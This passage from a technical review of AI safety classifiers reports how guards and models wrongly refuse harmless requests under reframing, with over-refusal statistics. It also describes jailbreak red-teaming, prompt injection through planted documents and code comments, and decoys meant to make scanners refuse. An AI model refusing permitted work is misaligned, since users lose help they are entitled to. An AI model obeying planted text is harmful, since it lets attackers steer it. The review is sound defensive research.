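Most of these flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. This was true of 70 of the 80 flips among harmful items (87.5%) and 35 of the 38 among harmless items (92%). The miss rate rose from 10% to 25%, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 10%, and accuracy fell from 94% to 82.5%.

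McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. If b items lost their flag and c items gained one, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If the frame had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is (70 − 10)²/80 = 45 for the harmful items and (35 − 3)²/38 ≈ 27 for the harmless ones, both far above that threshold. Pooling all 800 items reduces it to (73 − 45)²/118 ≈ 6.6, because the harmful items that lost a flag partly cancel the harmless items that gained one.

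The test measures only the imbalance between lost and gained flags, so it can't replace the flip rate. If 40 of the 400 harmful items had lost their flag and 40 had gained one, the statistic would be zero even though a fifth of the verdicts had changed. The test also assumes that the items are independent. If the 400 items were 100 requests in four settings each, the test would overstate the evidence. Karne avoided this problem by estimating the uncertainty through resampling whole requests, with all their versions.

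### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

XSTest is the usual test for wrongful blocks caused by vocabulary. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, along with harmful prompts for contrast. Current guards rarely flag the harmless ones. With thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary prompts, Karne found false-positive rates of 0% for WildGuard, 0.4% for Qwen3Guard, 1.6% for Llama Guard 3 and 4.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard. With 250 prompts, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

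Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* that their own guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts and missed 4.5% of the harmful ones. In the earlier results they cite for comparison, Llama Guard 3 missed 20% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 4 missed 22.5%.

Many XSTest prompts use a dangerous word in a harmless sense. A classifier can correctly allow them by learning that "kill" has several meanings, yet still block a toxicology student who asks about literal poison.

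OR-Bench gets closer to that case, because its harmless prompts are indirect requests that border on harmful subjects. A guard could therefore score well on it by treating indirect wording as a sign that a prompt is harmless, even though attackers also write indirectly. In Karne's experiments, a guard trained on OR-Bench prompts seems to have learned this shortcut. Neither benchmark measures verdict flips unless the tester writes a second version of each prompt.

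### Same topic, different intent

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows how much a good XSTest score can miss. Schwarz assembled 450 counterfactual pairs, each containing one request for harmful help and one for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand.

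Schwarz trained activation probes on five open models, using openly harmful requests from AdvBench and everyday instructions. Each probe's threshold was set once, to catch about 95% of a separate sample of AdvBench requests. The table shows how many requests each probe flagged in the main set of 70 pairs and in XSTest.

| Model that the probe reads | Harmful requests flagged, of 70 | Harmless partners flagged, of 70 | XSTest harmless prompts flagged, of 250 |
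|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

Anyone who checked only XSTest would have approved all five probes. But on the pairs, the Llama probe got both verdicts right just once in 70 attempts.

The probes' scores partly reflected intent, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores also varied from topic to topic, so no single threshold separated the two groups well. Even when Schwarz chose the threshold using other pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was 23% to 33%. Other kinds of probe, trained on the same data, flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

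These results concern simple probes with narrow training data, and a guard model might do much better. Schwarz also tested programs that only count words or short strings of letters. After the same training, their AUROC was about 0.98 on the broad test and 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs, barely above chance. This is good evidence that the pairs removed the obvious danger words as a cue.

However, when Schwarz trained the same kind of program on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was about 0.95. So the pairs contain cues of their own, perhaps because legitimate requests tend to mention analysis, research or defence. A classifier could learn to trust those words, which an attacker can use just as easily. Testers who build pairs should run this test with a word-counting program before they rely on a high score.

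*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on a much larger scale. Its dataset has more than 100,000 items in eight fields, including finance, law and computer security. For each unsafe example, a language model wrote a safe counterpart that kept the topic but reversed the intent.

### Verdicts under paraphrase

Paraphrasing is the mildest test of invariance because it keeps the topic and setting the same. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often paraphrasing changed the verdicts of six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. They paraphrased answers instead of prompts, and sorted the original answers by the guard's initial score.

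Fewer than 1% of the originals that a guard confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that flipped the verdict. The share was 24% to 83% for originals with middling scores and 36% to 75% for those confidently rated unsafe. The last result is more worrying because these are the items a guard is meant to catch.

These figures may overstate the problem because an original counted as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changed the verdict. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of doing so, an original with ten paraphrases would count as flipped about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Values of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% in the confidently unsafe group also suggest that it contained few items.

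The biggest doubt is whether the paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote them and judged whether they were equivalent. On a standard benchmark of human-rated sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it called equivalent met the researchers' standard of similarity. A much stricter setting raised its precision above 90%, but it then recognised under 7% of the equivalent pairs. In one of the paper's examples, an order to let nobody in became an order to prevent unauthorised access, and Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new order arguably means something different, so the guard may have been right to score it differently.

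A guard's flip rate can fall while its accuracy also falls. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give all paraphrases of a text similar scores. One version of the training cut the average flip rate for middling items in the three larger guards from 52% to 14%, but accuracy on a labelled benchmark fell by 0.7 percentage points. The guards had apparently become more consistent by rating nearly everything safer.

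### When a setting really does change the harm

A change of setting belongs in an invariance test only if the correct label stays the same, so the policy has to establish which changes qualify before testing starts. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives nurses more detail about overdoses than it gives other users. If the policy accepts a user's word, adding "I'm a nurse" should change some verdicts. If it accepts only verified accounts, adding that sentence should change none, and the tester should vary the account status instead. If this isn't settled first, the same changed verdict will count as a failure or a success depending on who reviews it.

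Some cases will remain in dispute. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because the campaigners and researchers they consulted didn't agree on when a joke is hateful. This kept the labels clean but made the test easier than real moderation. A better option might be to keep disputed cases in a separate group and report their flip rate without calling any flip an error.

The test also has to use the policy that the classifier is supposed to enforce. WildGuard caught 88% of the unsafe items about online communities in Kang and colleagues' dataset but only 50% of those about code generation, which include requests for insecure or biased code. WildGuard may have passed those requests because its policy had no rule against them, rather than because it misinterpreted them.

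### Wrong labels and unreliable judges

The flip rate that She and colleagues used can be computed without labels, but the negative share depends on them. If a benchmark wrongly lists a harmless question as harmful, a flip from "unsafe" to "safe" will count as a new error even though it is a correction.

Researchers increasingly use language models to look for labeling mistakes. Schwarz had one review all 900 requests separately, and it agreed with the manual labels 94.2% of the time. Dropping the pairs in which it contradicted a label left 432 of 450 and changed no AUROC by more than 0.023, so disputed labels can't explain the main result. Hu had two models from different companies relabel 150 items. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.89 and 0.87 between each model and the labels, and 0.92 between the two models. Agreement was high, but models with similar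 training may share misconceptions, and the guard under test may share them too.

Karne's study has a clearer example of a judge mislabelling replies. Two people who checked whether replies had given harmful help agreed almost perfectly with each other (kappa 0.95), but much less with the model that had labelled all the replies (0.60 and 0.63). In most of the disagreements, the model had labelled a reply evasive and the people labelled it helpful, so the study probably undercounts harmful answers.

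Judges can also distort the test items. Karne had a language model rewrite each request until two judges accepted the result, and 242 of the 647 sets needed more than one attempt. Repeated attempts favour wordings that the judges accept, including any accepted by mistake. One of the judges was also the model that did most of the rewriting. Karne discarded 24 sets in which the judges had accepted two near-paraphrases as clearly different in explicitness. People therefore need to check a random sample of the items the judges accepted, as Karne did, as well as the items the judges disagreed about.

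### Tests that leak into training data

A public test becomes less useful once developers train on it. According to Mishra and colleagues, the original Latent Guard recipe takes some of its harmless training examples from XSTest, so a good XSTest score for a monitor built that way would mean very little.

Training on data similar to the test also raises a guard's score, even without any copying. Islam and colleagues trained the same guard design on three datasets and tested each version on all three. Each version did best on its own dataset. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the version trained on it had an F1 score of 84%, while the other two had 70% and 69%. A published comparison between two guards may therefore mostly reflect which guard's training data was more like the test.

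Developers can remove test items that match their training text. When Karne did this, 313 of 2,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, almost 16%, were exact or near copies. But a search for matching text won't find an old template with new words in it, and outsiders can't run the search if a company keeps its training data private.

The kinds of change used in a test can leak into training data, just as the test items can. Wang and colleagues retrained a filter on their altered messages and reduced its error rate to between 0% and 5.9%, but they measured this with the same eleven kinds of change. Pinneri and Louizos tested their trained guards on styles missing from the training data, including legalese and pirate talk. Most flip rates fell, but three of the six guards flipped more often on originals they had confidently rated safe. To find out whether a guard has learned to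 ignore frames, testers should keep some kinds of frame out of training, keep those tests private, and write new ones when the guard changes.

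## Training classifiers to look past topic and wording

A developer whose guard fails a frame test can try to fix its training data by including every topic, word and style under both labels, so that none of them predicts the label on its own. In the odds formula from Bayes' rule, a cue that is equally common in harmful and harmless training examples has a multiplier of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that a request is harmful. To reduce its errors further, the classifier has to use something else, ideally the purpose of the request.

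Developers can balance only the cues they have thought of, and every new batch of examples has its own style. Karne, whose rewrites showed how often guards miss indirect requests, also trained guards on those rewrites. The results show how easily a guard can learn a new shortcut in place of an old one.

### Rewrites under one label, then under both

Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Karne trained each version on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, then reset its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The main test used the 105 held-out requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. In the table, "Three wordings" means the indirect, direct and blunt versions of each text. The figures are averages over three training runs.

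| Harmful training examples | Harmless training examples | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught in 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts and OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
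| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings and OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Rewriting only the harmful requests raised the share caught to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless prompts. Nearly all the indirect text in its training data was harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of danger. A language model wrote the rewrites, so the guard may also have learned to recognise that model's prose.

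Karne then had 450 harmless prompts rewritten in the same three ways and used them as the harmless examples. False alarms on indirect text fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. The guard's scores had improved beyond what a change of threshold could achieve, since the untouched guard caught only 68% even when Karne let it flag 10% of ordinary prompts.

The same experiment on Llama Guard 3 had a similar result. Training on harmful rewrites alone raised the share of indirect harmful prompts it caught from 5% to 99%, but it also flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. After training on both harmful and harmless rewrites, it caught 91% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones.

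These figures are probably inflated because the held-out requests came from the same sources and rewriting process as the training requests. On the harder test in the last column, the gain from balanced rewrites was 11 percentage points instead of 65. The 24 test sets are also less varied than 24 separate benchmarks would be, since 21 of them are versions of one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, in different styles and languages.

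### Why adding hard negatives backfired

Hard negatives are harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones. Adding them can make a guard block less, which is why they are a natural remedy for overblocking, but it can also make the guard miss more harmful requests. OR-Bench offers thousands of such examples. When Karne trained a guard on the ordinary data alone, it caught 42% of indirect harmful requests. With 1,350 OR-Bench prompts added to that data, it caught only 4%, far below the 24% it caught before any of this training.

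The odds formula suggests this happened because the guard had learned to treat indirect requests on sensitive subjects as safe. OR-Bench's mostly indirect requests made up half of the harmless examples. The harmful examples were in their original wording, and only about 2% of Karne's original requests were indirect. If every OR-Bench prompt were indirect and every ordinary prompt direct, indirect wording would multiply the odds of harm by about 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. A request that looked 90% likely to be harmful on all other evidence would drop to about 26%.

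When the three wordings appeared under both labels, a third of the harmful examples were indirect. Adding OR-Bench to that mixture made two thirds of the harmless examples indirect, so the multiplier was about 0.5. The guard still caught 91% of Karne's indirect requests, but on the SORRY-Bench sets that use persuasion, such as appeals to authority or evidence, the share it caught fell from 36% to under 4%. The guard apparently learned from Karne's rewrites to recognise harm in their indirect style, and from OR-Bench to treat a different indirect style, which persuasive attacks share, as harmless.

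So hard negatives can help or hurt, depending on the harmful examples in the same training set. A developer who adds many harmless prompts in a new style probably needs to add harmful prompts in that style too.

### Matched negatives and a reminder of the old verdicts

Balancing the wording did not solve the problem with danger words. The guard flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts before training and 9.4% after training on balanced rewrites. Training on the original harmful requests instead raised the figure to 13.7%, so the rewrites were not the cause. In both training sets, danger words appeared in the harmful examples but hardly ever in the harmless ones.

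Karne tried two remedies together. The matched negatives were 450 harmless requests that contain danger words, each in the same three wordings, so that the vocabulary appeared under the "safe" label at every level of explicitness. The other remedy was distillation, which here means penalising the new guard for moving away from the untouched guard's verdicts on harmless examples:

loss = −log p(correct label) + w · KL(new verdict, old verdict).

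KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and the weight w is zero for harmful examples. Training therefore penalizes the new guard for changing its predictions on harmless requests but not on harmful ones.

The two remedies cut false alarms on XSTest from 9.4% to 4.8%. Matched negatives alone brought them to 6.8%, so each remedy seems to have contributed, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. More than tripling the number of matched negatives made no further difference. Ordinary harmless examples also mattered. When Karne used only the danger-word examples as harmless training examples, the guard gave very high scores to many ordinary prompts. Its threshold then had to be so high that it caught just 40% of the indirect harmful requests.

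The extra remedies weakened protection against persuasion. The guard caught 23% of those prompts, down from 36%, though the untouched guard caught only 8%. Its 4.8% false-alarm rate on XSTest is also still twelve times the untouched guard's. A service for toxicologists might accept that trade-off, but one mainly concerned with persuasive attackers might prefer to keep the balanced rewrites without the extra remedies.

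### Generating both sides from written rules

Karne's method starts with a collection of existing requests. Another way to cover a subject evenly is to write down what is allowed and what isn't, then have a language model generate examples of both. Anthropic introduced this approach for safety classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The researchers called the written rules a constitution and used the generated examples to train separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. To change the rules, a developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

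The finished classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. In the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, using one fortieth of the compute needed to run their exchange classifier on all traffic. Most of the saving came from screening traffic first with classifiers that use less compute. These figures show that the complete system is practical, but they can't show how much the constitution contributed.

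*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that Astroware AI built in the same way and released openly in July 2026. The guard's constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. Twenty-nine of the policies cover harmful subjects and the harmless requests closest to them, and the other 17 cover ordinary subjects such as cooking and programming.

Astroware's main addition to Anthropic's method is a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory. For arson, the constitution lists words that both arsonists and other people use, and legitimate activities that a guard might mistake for arson, such as investigating fires. A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless one together, keeping the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible while changing the purpose. The harmless request takes one of nine angles, including law, history, journalism and forensic work.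 Astroware also applies disguises such as role-play to both requests, so that the disguise doesn't predict the label.

The whole dataset has about 1.26 million examples, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary. Astroware puts each pair, with all its translations and variants, entirely in either the training set or the test set. If a pair were split between the two, the guard could do well on the test by recognising the topic.

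The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best other open guard. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. A version with 4 billion parameters averaged about 92, but Astroware gives its false-positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

### What the pairs contribute

No published test isolates the effect of HaloGuard's pairs. That would require training the same model on the same amount of data without them, and *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report this. Comparing the guard with its competitors doesn't isolate the effect either, because they also differ in underlying model, dataset and thresholds.

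HaloGuard's high scores may also be due to familiarity with the benchmarks. Astroware used the training portions of ToxicChat, Aegis and WildGuard as models of how real prompts are written. HaloGuard's two largest leads over the best competing guard are on ToxicChat (83.5 against 75.6) and WildGuard's test set (95.9 against 88.9). Islam and colleagues had already found that training on ToxicChat raises a guard's score there by about 14 points. But familiarity can't fully explain the scores, because HaloGuard did worse than several competitors on Aegis and slightly better than all of them on OpenAI's moderation set, which isn't on the list of sources.

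Astroware attributes most of the guard's apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. After reviewing 1,420 errors, it judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts, which would reduce the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men that a benchmark had labelled harmful. But the review applied Astroware's own rules and covered only the guard's errors, so it excluded any harmful prompts that both a benchmark and the guard had wrongly classed as safe.

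The guard does much worse on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test. The smaller model wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless English prompts, 63% of those in Southeast Asian languages and 69% of those in Indian languages. Astroware attributes the last two rates to limited coverage of those languages. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the English rate, which shows that the pairs have not taught the guard to recognise harmless intent in general.

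HaloGuard's pairs may also have cues of their own, as Schwarz's did, because the nine harmless angles could leave telltale words. Disguising both members of a pair helps, but Astroware doesn't report checking for such cues with a word-counting program like the one Schwarz used.

### Training on the harmless parts of harmful requests

Xue and colleagues provide better evidence that close matching matters. They had traced wrongful refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training requests, so they trained the model to answer those parts. They removed the harm from 248 harmful requests, paired the results with helpful answers, and used these pairs in place of about 22,000 generic instructions. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 variant.

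| Harmless training data | Everyday requests refused | Maths problems refused | Database tasks refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5% | 0% | 0.8% | 17% | 86% |
| 22,000 generic instructions | 57% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21% | 1% | 5% | 59% | 8.0% |
| Loose paraphrases of the matched examples | 60% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 4.2% |

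Fewer than 250 closely matched examples prevented far more wrongful refusals than 22,000 generic ones. When the researchers kept the method but matched the examples less closely to the harmful requests (last row), refusals of everyday requests rose back to about the level that generic instructions had produced. So the benefit depended on how close the match was, not merely on replacing the generic dataset.

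The method also made the model less safe, since it answered 8.0% of the harmful requests instead of 1.4%. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, the share rose more, from 8% to 25%. They write that the matched examples reduced refusals below the untrained model's level, but on all five harmless test sets, their figures show this model refusing more often than it did before training. The method reversed much of the increase in harmless prompts refused after safety training, but the model still refused 59% of hard OR-Bench prompts, which is very high.

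### Making the classifier state the intent

A classifier trained on matched examples has to learn indirectly that intent is the difference. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tried teaching intent directly. Six students read prompts from WildGuard's data, wrote one sentence about what each user was trying to get, and labelled the prompt safe or harmful. The dataset covers 1,275 prompts, chosen because an earlier set of classifiers had been unsure about them.

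The simplest test compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained to give only the label and one trained to write the intent and then the label. On two validation sets, the label-only model had an F1 of 66.8% and the model that wrote the intent first had 75.0%. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step did not bring a comparable gain, so learning from people's descriptions of intent seems to have helped beyond the effect of writing more before the label.

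The best model came from reinforcement learning. It wrote its reasoning, an intent and a label, and received a reward

R = R_format · R_label · R_length · R_intent.

Another language model judged whether the classifier's stated intent matched the human description. The reward terms were multiplied, so a wrong label received no reward even if the intent matched. The classifier averaged 83.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 81.8% for a version rewarded only for its format and label, 81.5% for GPT-5.4 and 80.9% for the best dedicated guard model.

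Rewarding intent raised F1 from 90.4% to 95.8% on XSTest and from 68.5% to 74.3% on ToxicChat, but F1 fell slightly on WildGuard's test set, which contains many deliberately disguised requests. This is consistent with the guard getting better at recognising harmless requests but no better at detecting harmful ones behind a cover story. Ferrao and colleagues found that their simpler model often failed on disguised requests because its description of the user's intent repeated the cover story. That model also sometimes described a harmless intent accurately but flagged the request anyway.

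People also find intent hard to judge. On prompts that more than one student labelled, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.55. The students disagreed with WildGuard's original labels on about 28% of prompts. This disagreement is understandable because the prompts are borderline cases, but it limits how much a classifier can learn from them.

### Asking which label better explains the text

A guard that predicts a label from a text can rely on a single revealing word. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reversed the question by asking how probable the text is under each label. Their guard computes

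s(x) = log P(x | unsafe) − log P(x | safe)

and flags the text x if the score is above zero. To estimate the two probabilities, it hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. Every word can now affect the verdict, so one alarming phrase has to compete with the rest of the sentence.

The resulting model, LLaDA-Guard, had an average F1 of 84.9% on six benchmarks, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8%. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, however, LLaDA-Guard was right 88% of the time and WildGuard 77%. Llama Guard 3 was right on 95% of those prompts but averaged only 78% on the main benchmarks.

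Lek and colleagues also tested whether the prompt affects the verdict on an answer by pairing the same 250 safe answers with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of answers flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard, but by less than half a point for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma. Those last two use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers, so a much simpler design can also prevent this error.

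To isolate the effect of the new scoring method, the researchers had LLaDA-Guard output a label directly, using the same weights. Its average F1 was about four points lower. Nearly all of the difference came from judging answers, and on XSTest the gap was 0.2 points. The comparison favours the new method because the weights had been trained for filling in words. A model trained from the start to predict labels might have shown a smaller gap.

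A more basic limit is that the method doesn't correct a lopsided dataset, although it makes a classifier consider more of the evidence. If the words were independent, s(x) would be the sum of the logarithms of the multipliers in the odds formula, so a danger word that is 18 times as common in unsafe text would still add log 18. LLaDA-Guard, trained on WildGuard's data and Aegis 2.0, could combine this scoring with balanced examples. It is also slower to run because it scores the text under both labels with three different sets of hidden words.

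### Attackers who adapt

The benchmarks for all these methods use requests fixed before the test. A real attacker can keep changing a request until one version passes, and needs only one style that the developer forgot to balance. Some attackers wouldn't have to search, because Karne's balanced guard still missed 64% of the prompts in well-known persuasive styles.

Astroware plans to test HaloGuard against attackers who adapt. In each weekly cycle, outsiders attack a guarded AI agent for four days, and the company then spends three days retraining the guard on the attacks that worked. But *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no results from these cycles and leaves measuring the improvement to future work. Retraining on last week's attacks could repeat the OR-Bench mistake in reverse if the new harmful examples have a style that no harmless example shares.

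Anthropic has the strongest evidence. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. However, the 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on a later version, which Anthropic tested mainly with automated attacks. The successor system had to fix a weakness in the original design, which judged outputs without the surrounding conversation. Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system for another 1,700 hours and reported strong protection.

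Those testers were trying to extract harmful answers. Karne, Astroware, Xue, Ferrao and Lek did not test their training methods against attackers with the opposite aim of getting other people's harmless requests blocked. Most of their training examples are single requests, whereas Li and colleagues' planted documents work by surrounding a harmless question with reasons to refuse it. To find out whether balanced training helps against such attacks, testers would have to let attackers query the finished guard repeatedly, trying both to get harmful requests passed and to get harmless ones blocked. They would also have to keep the guard's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic fixed and report how often attackers succeed as the number of attempts grows.

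## Designing the pipeline around a classifier that can be fooled

An attacker who can keep trying will probably find something that fools even a carefully trained classifier, so the surrounding software has to limit the damage from a wrong or missing verdict. Ordinary code can provide much of this protection, because it can track where each piece of text came from and control what happens after a refusal. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, but most of the rules for handling refusals are still only recommendations.

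### Labelling text by its source

When an application builds a prompt, it can distinguish the words the user typed from text that came from a web page, an uploaded file or stored memory. If it joins them all into one string, the model has to infer where each passage came from. The application can avoid this by labeling each passage with its source and keeping the label until it has finished with the request.

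Labels can show the model which text to distrust. Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, marks untrusted passages so the model can tell them apart from the developer's instructions. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), it cut the success rate of prompt injection from over 50% to below 2%. But an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source tools that use language models to find security flaws in code. One of them, raptor, surrounds untrusted text with a tag containing a one-time value, which an attacker can't copy in advance.

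Marking defends against planted instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that current defences largely miss false claims that the model is supposed to believe, so marking may do little against Li and colleagues' planted documents.

The labels are still useful because the application can act on them directly. If a guard flags a passage from a web page, the application can drop the page, tell the user which page caused the problem, and avoid recording a violation against the user's account. None of this depends on how the model interprets the label. These uses are recommendations without a measured success rate.

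### Judging the request apart from the material

A guard that reads only the user's own words gives the same verdict no matter what text the application adds, so retrieved passages can't cause the verdict changes that She et al. measured.

Checking only the request can miss harm that lies in the added material or in the combination of the two. For example, a classifier that sees only a request to carry out the steps in an attached file can't tell what those steps are. A safer design checks the request alone, each added passage, and the finished answer together with the request.

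More checks normally mean more false alarms, as Chen, Wu and Hu found when they split long inputs into pieces. With source labels, however, the pipeline can block only the flagged passage, so the user loses one source to a false alarm instead of the entire answer.

The main model's own refusals are harder to handle because the model has to read the request and the retrieved passages together. If it refuses, the application can ask again without the passages. An answer on the second attempt would suggest that the passages caused the refusal. Unlike the second check that Li and colleagues tried, this retry doesn't expose the model to the planted document again. Removing the passages also shouldn't generally make harmful answers more likely, since Nawal and colleagues found that relevant pages weaken refusals.

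The disadvantage is that the model has to answer from memory. That may be fine for a question about history, but a shop's support assistant can't explain the refund policy without the page that contains it. Li and colleagues tested six defences but not this kind of retry, so its benefit is a prediction.

### Treating text in a file as evidence

Some code-review tools already follow Fetterman's advice to treat text inside a sample as evidence. Evron reports that OpenAI's Codex Security tells its model to treat a repository's text as data, and dismisses a suspected flaw only if the code itself provides counterevidence. A comment saying someone has already checked the code doesn't count. Another safeguard in raptor reopens findings that the model dropped because of planted text.

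Experiments suggest that telling the model to distrust misleading text is not enough. *ALIBI* (2026) tested defences against misleading comments in code, using four programs that look for vulnerabilities. Telling the model to distrust comments gave little protection and sometimes made the attack more successful. Cleaning up the comments before the model read the code gave the strongest protection in all four.

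Removing text has side effects, however. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) found that stripping comments and compiler directives stopped every attack hidden in them, but also changed verdicts on code that nobody had tampered with. Llama 3.1 8B correctly flagged 1,685 vulnerable functions after the stripping, up from 1,552. The increase means that the model had been reacting to text that doesn't affect what the program does. Comments appeared in 57% of the functions, so the defence alters a large share of ordinary code.

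Both experiments examined vulnerabilities that the model wrongly judged safe, whereas a decoy is meant to make the model refuse. Stripping comments would have removed the decoys from Hades and GuardBreaker, but not the alarming function names in the fingerprinting script. A scanner should keep a copy of what it strips out, because a paragraph addressed to an AI analyst may be the clearest sign that a file is suspicious.

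### Recording a refusal as "no verdict"

Evron found three tools that treated any reply in an unexpected format as if the model had found no vulnerability. One of them accepted a finding only when the reply began with a particular word, so it would record no vulnerability if the model refused.

The pipeline should accept only a short list of valid verdicts and record everything else as "no verdict", along with a reason such as a refusal, a timeout or an unreadable reply. The software then doesn't have to recognise refusals, which is useful because searches for stock refusal phrases miss unusual ones. It should also record how much of the file the model read, since a "clean" verdict based on the first tenth of a file doesn't cover the rest.

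Evron bases this on a principle that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. They argued that a system should deny access unless it has a reason to grant it, because a mistake then usually causes a refusal that somebody notices. A mistake in a system that grants access by default can go unnoticed for a long time. For a scanner, this means treating a file as unchecked until a check succeeds.

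Evron chose the 12 tools as illustrations, helps maintain two of them, and didn't measure how often these faults hide real vulnerabilities. The maintainers have since fixed many of the faults. But the faults are easy to verify in the tools' code, and a better language model wouldn't remove them.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving such decisions to ordinary code. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) attacked nine defences meant to stop a model from revealing a secret in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. When fixed rules in separate software checked each reply before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is much easier than recognising harm, so a fixed rule can't replace the classifier. But it can check just as easily whether the classifier's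 reply contains a valid verdict. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

### What to do with a file that has no verdict

Suppose a scanner receives 100,000 files a day, and its language model refuses to analyse 207 of them. Of these, 200 are harmless, such as biosecurity software, and 7 are malicious files with decoys. If the scanner fails open, it passes all 7 malicious files. If it fails closed and sends every refusal to a person, it passes none of them, but staff must review 207 files a day.

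The scanner also has two intermediate options. It can rely on checks that don't involve a language model, such as running the program and watching what it does, or it can ask a second model and involve a person only if that model refuses too. The table uses invented numbers. In it, the checks without a language model catch 90% of the malware, while the second model gives a verdict on 80% of the refused files and misses 5% of the malicious ones it judges. We also assume that neither option raises false alarms and that the human reviewers make no mistakes.

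| What the scanner does after a refusal | Malicious files passed per day | Human reviews per day | Human reviews per day during a decoy flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the file | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes it unless non-language checks find malware | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a second model, then a person if needed | about 0.3 | 41 | 441 |
| Holds it for a person | 0 | 207 | 2,207 |

The last column shows what happens if an attacker plants decoys in 6,000 harmless files a day. If a third of them draw refusals, the scanner leaves another 2,000 files without a verdict. Suppose the staff can review 300 files a day. Normally they finish with time to spare, but during the attack they fall behind by 1,907 files on the first day. If they work in random order, they will reach about 27 of the 200 harmless files that honest users submitted and about one of the 7 malicious files.

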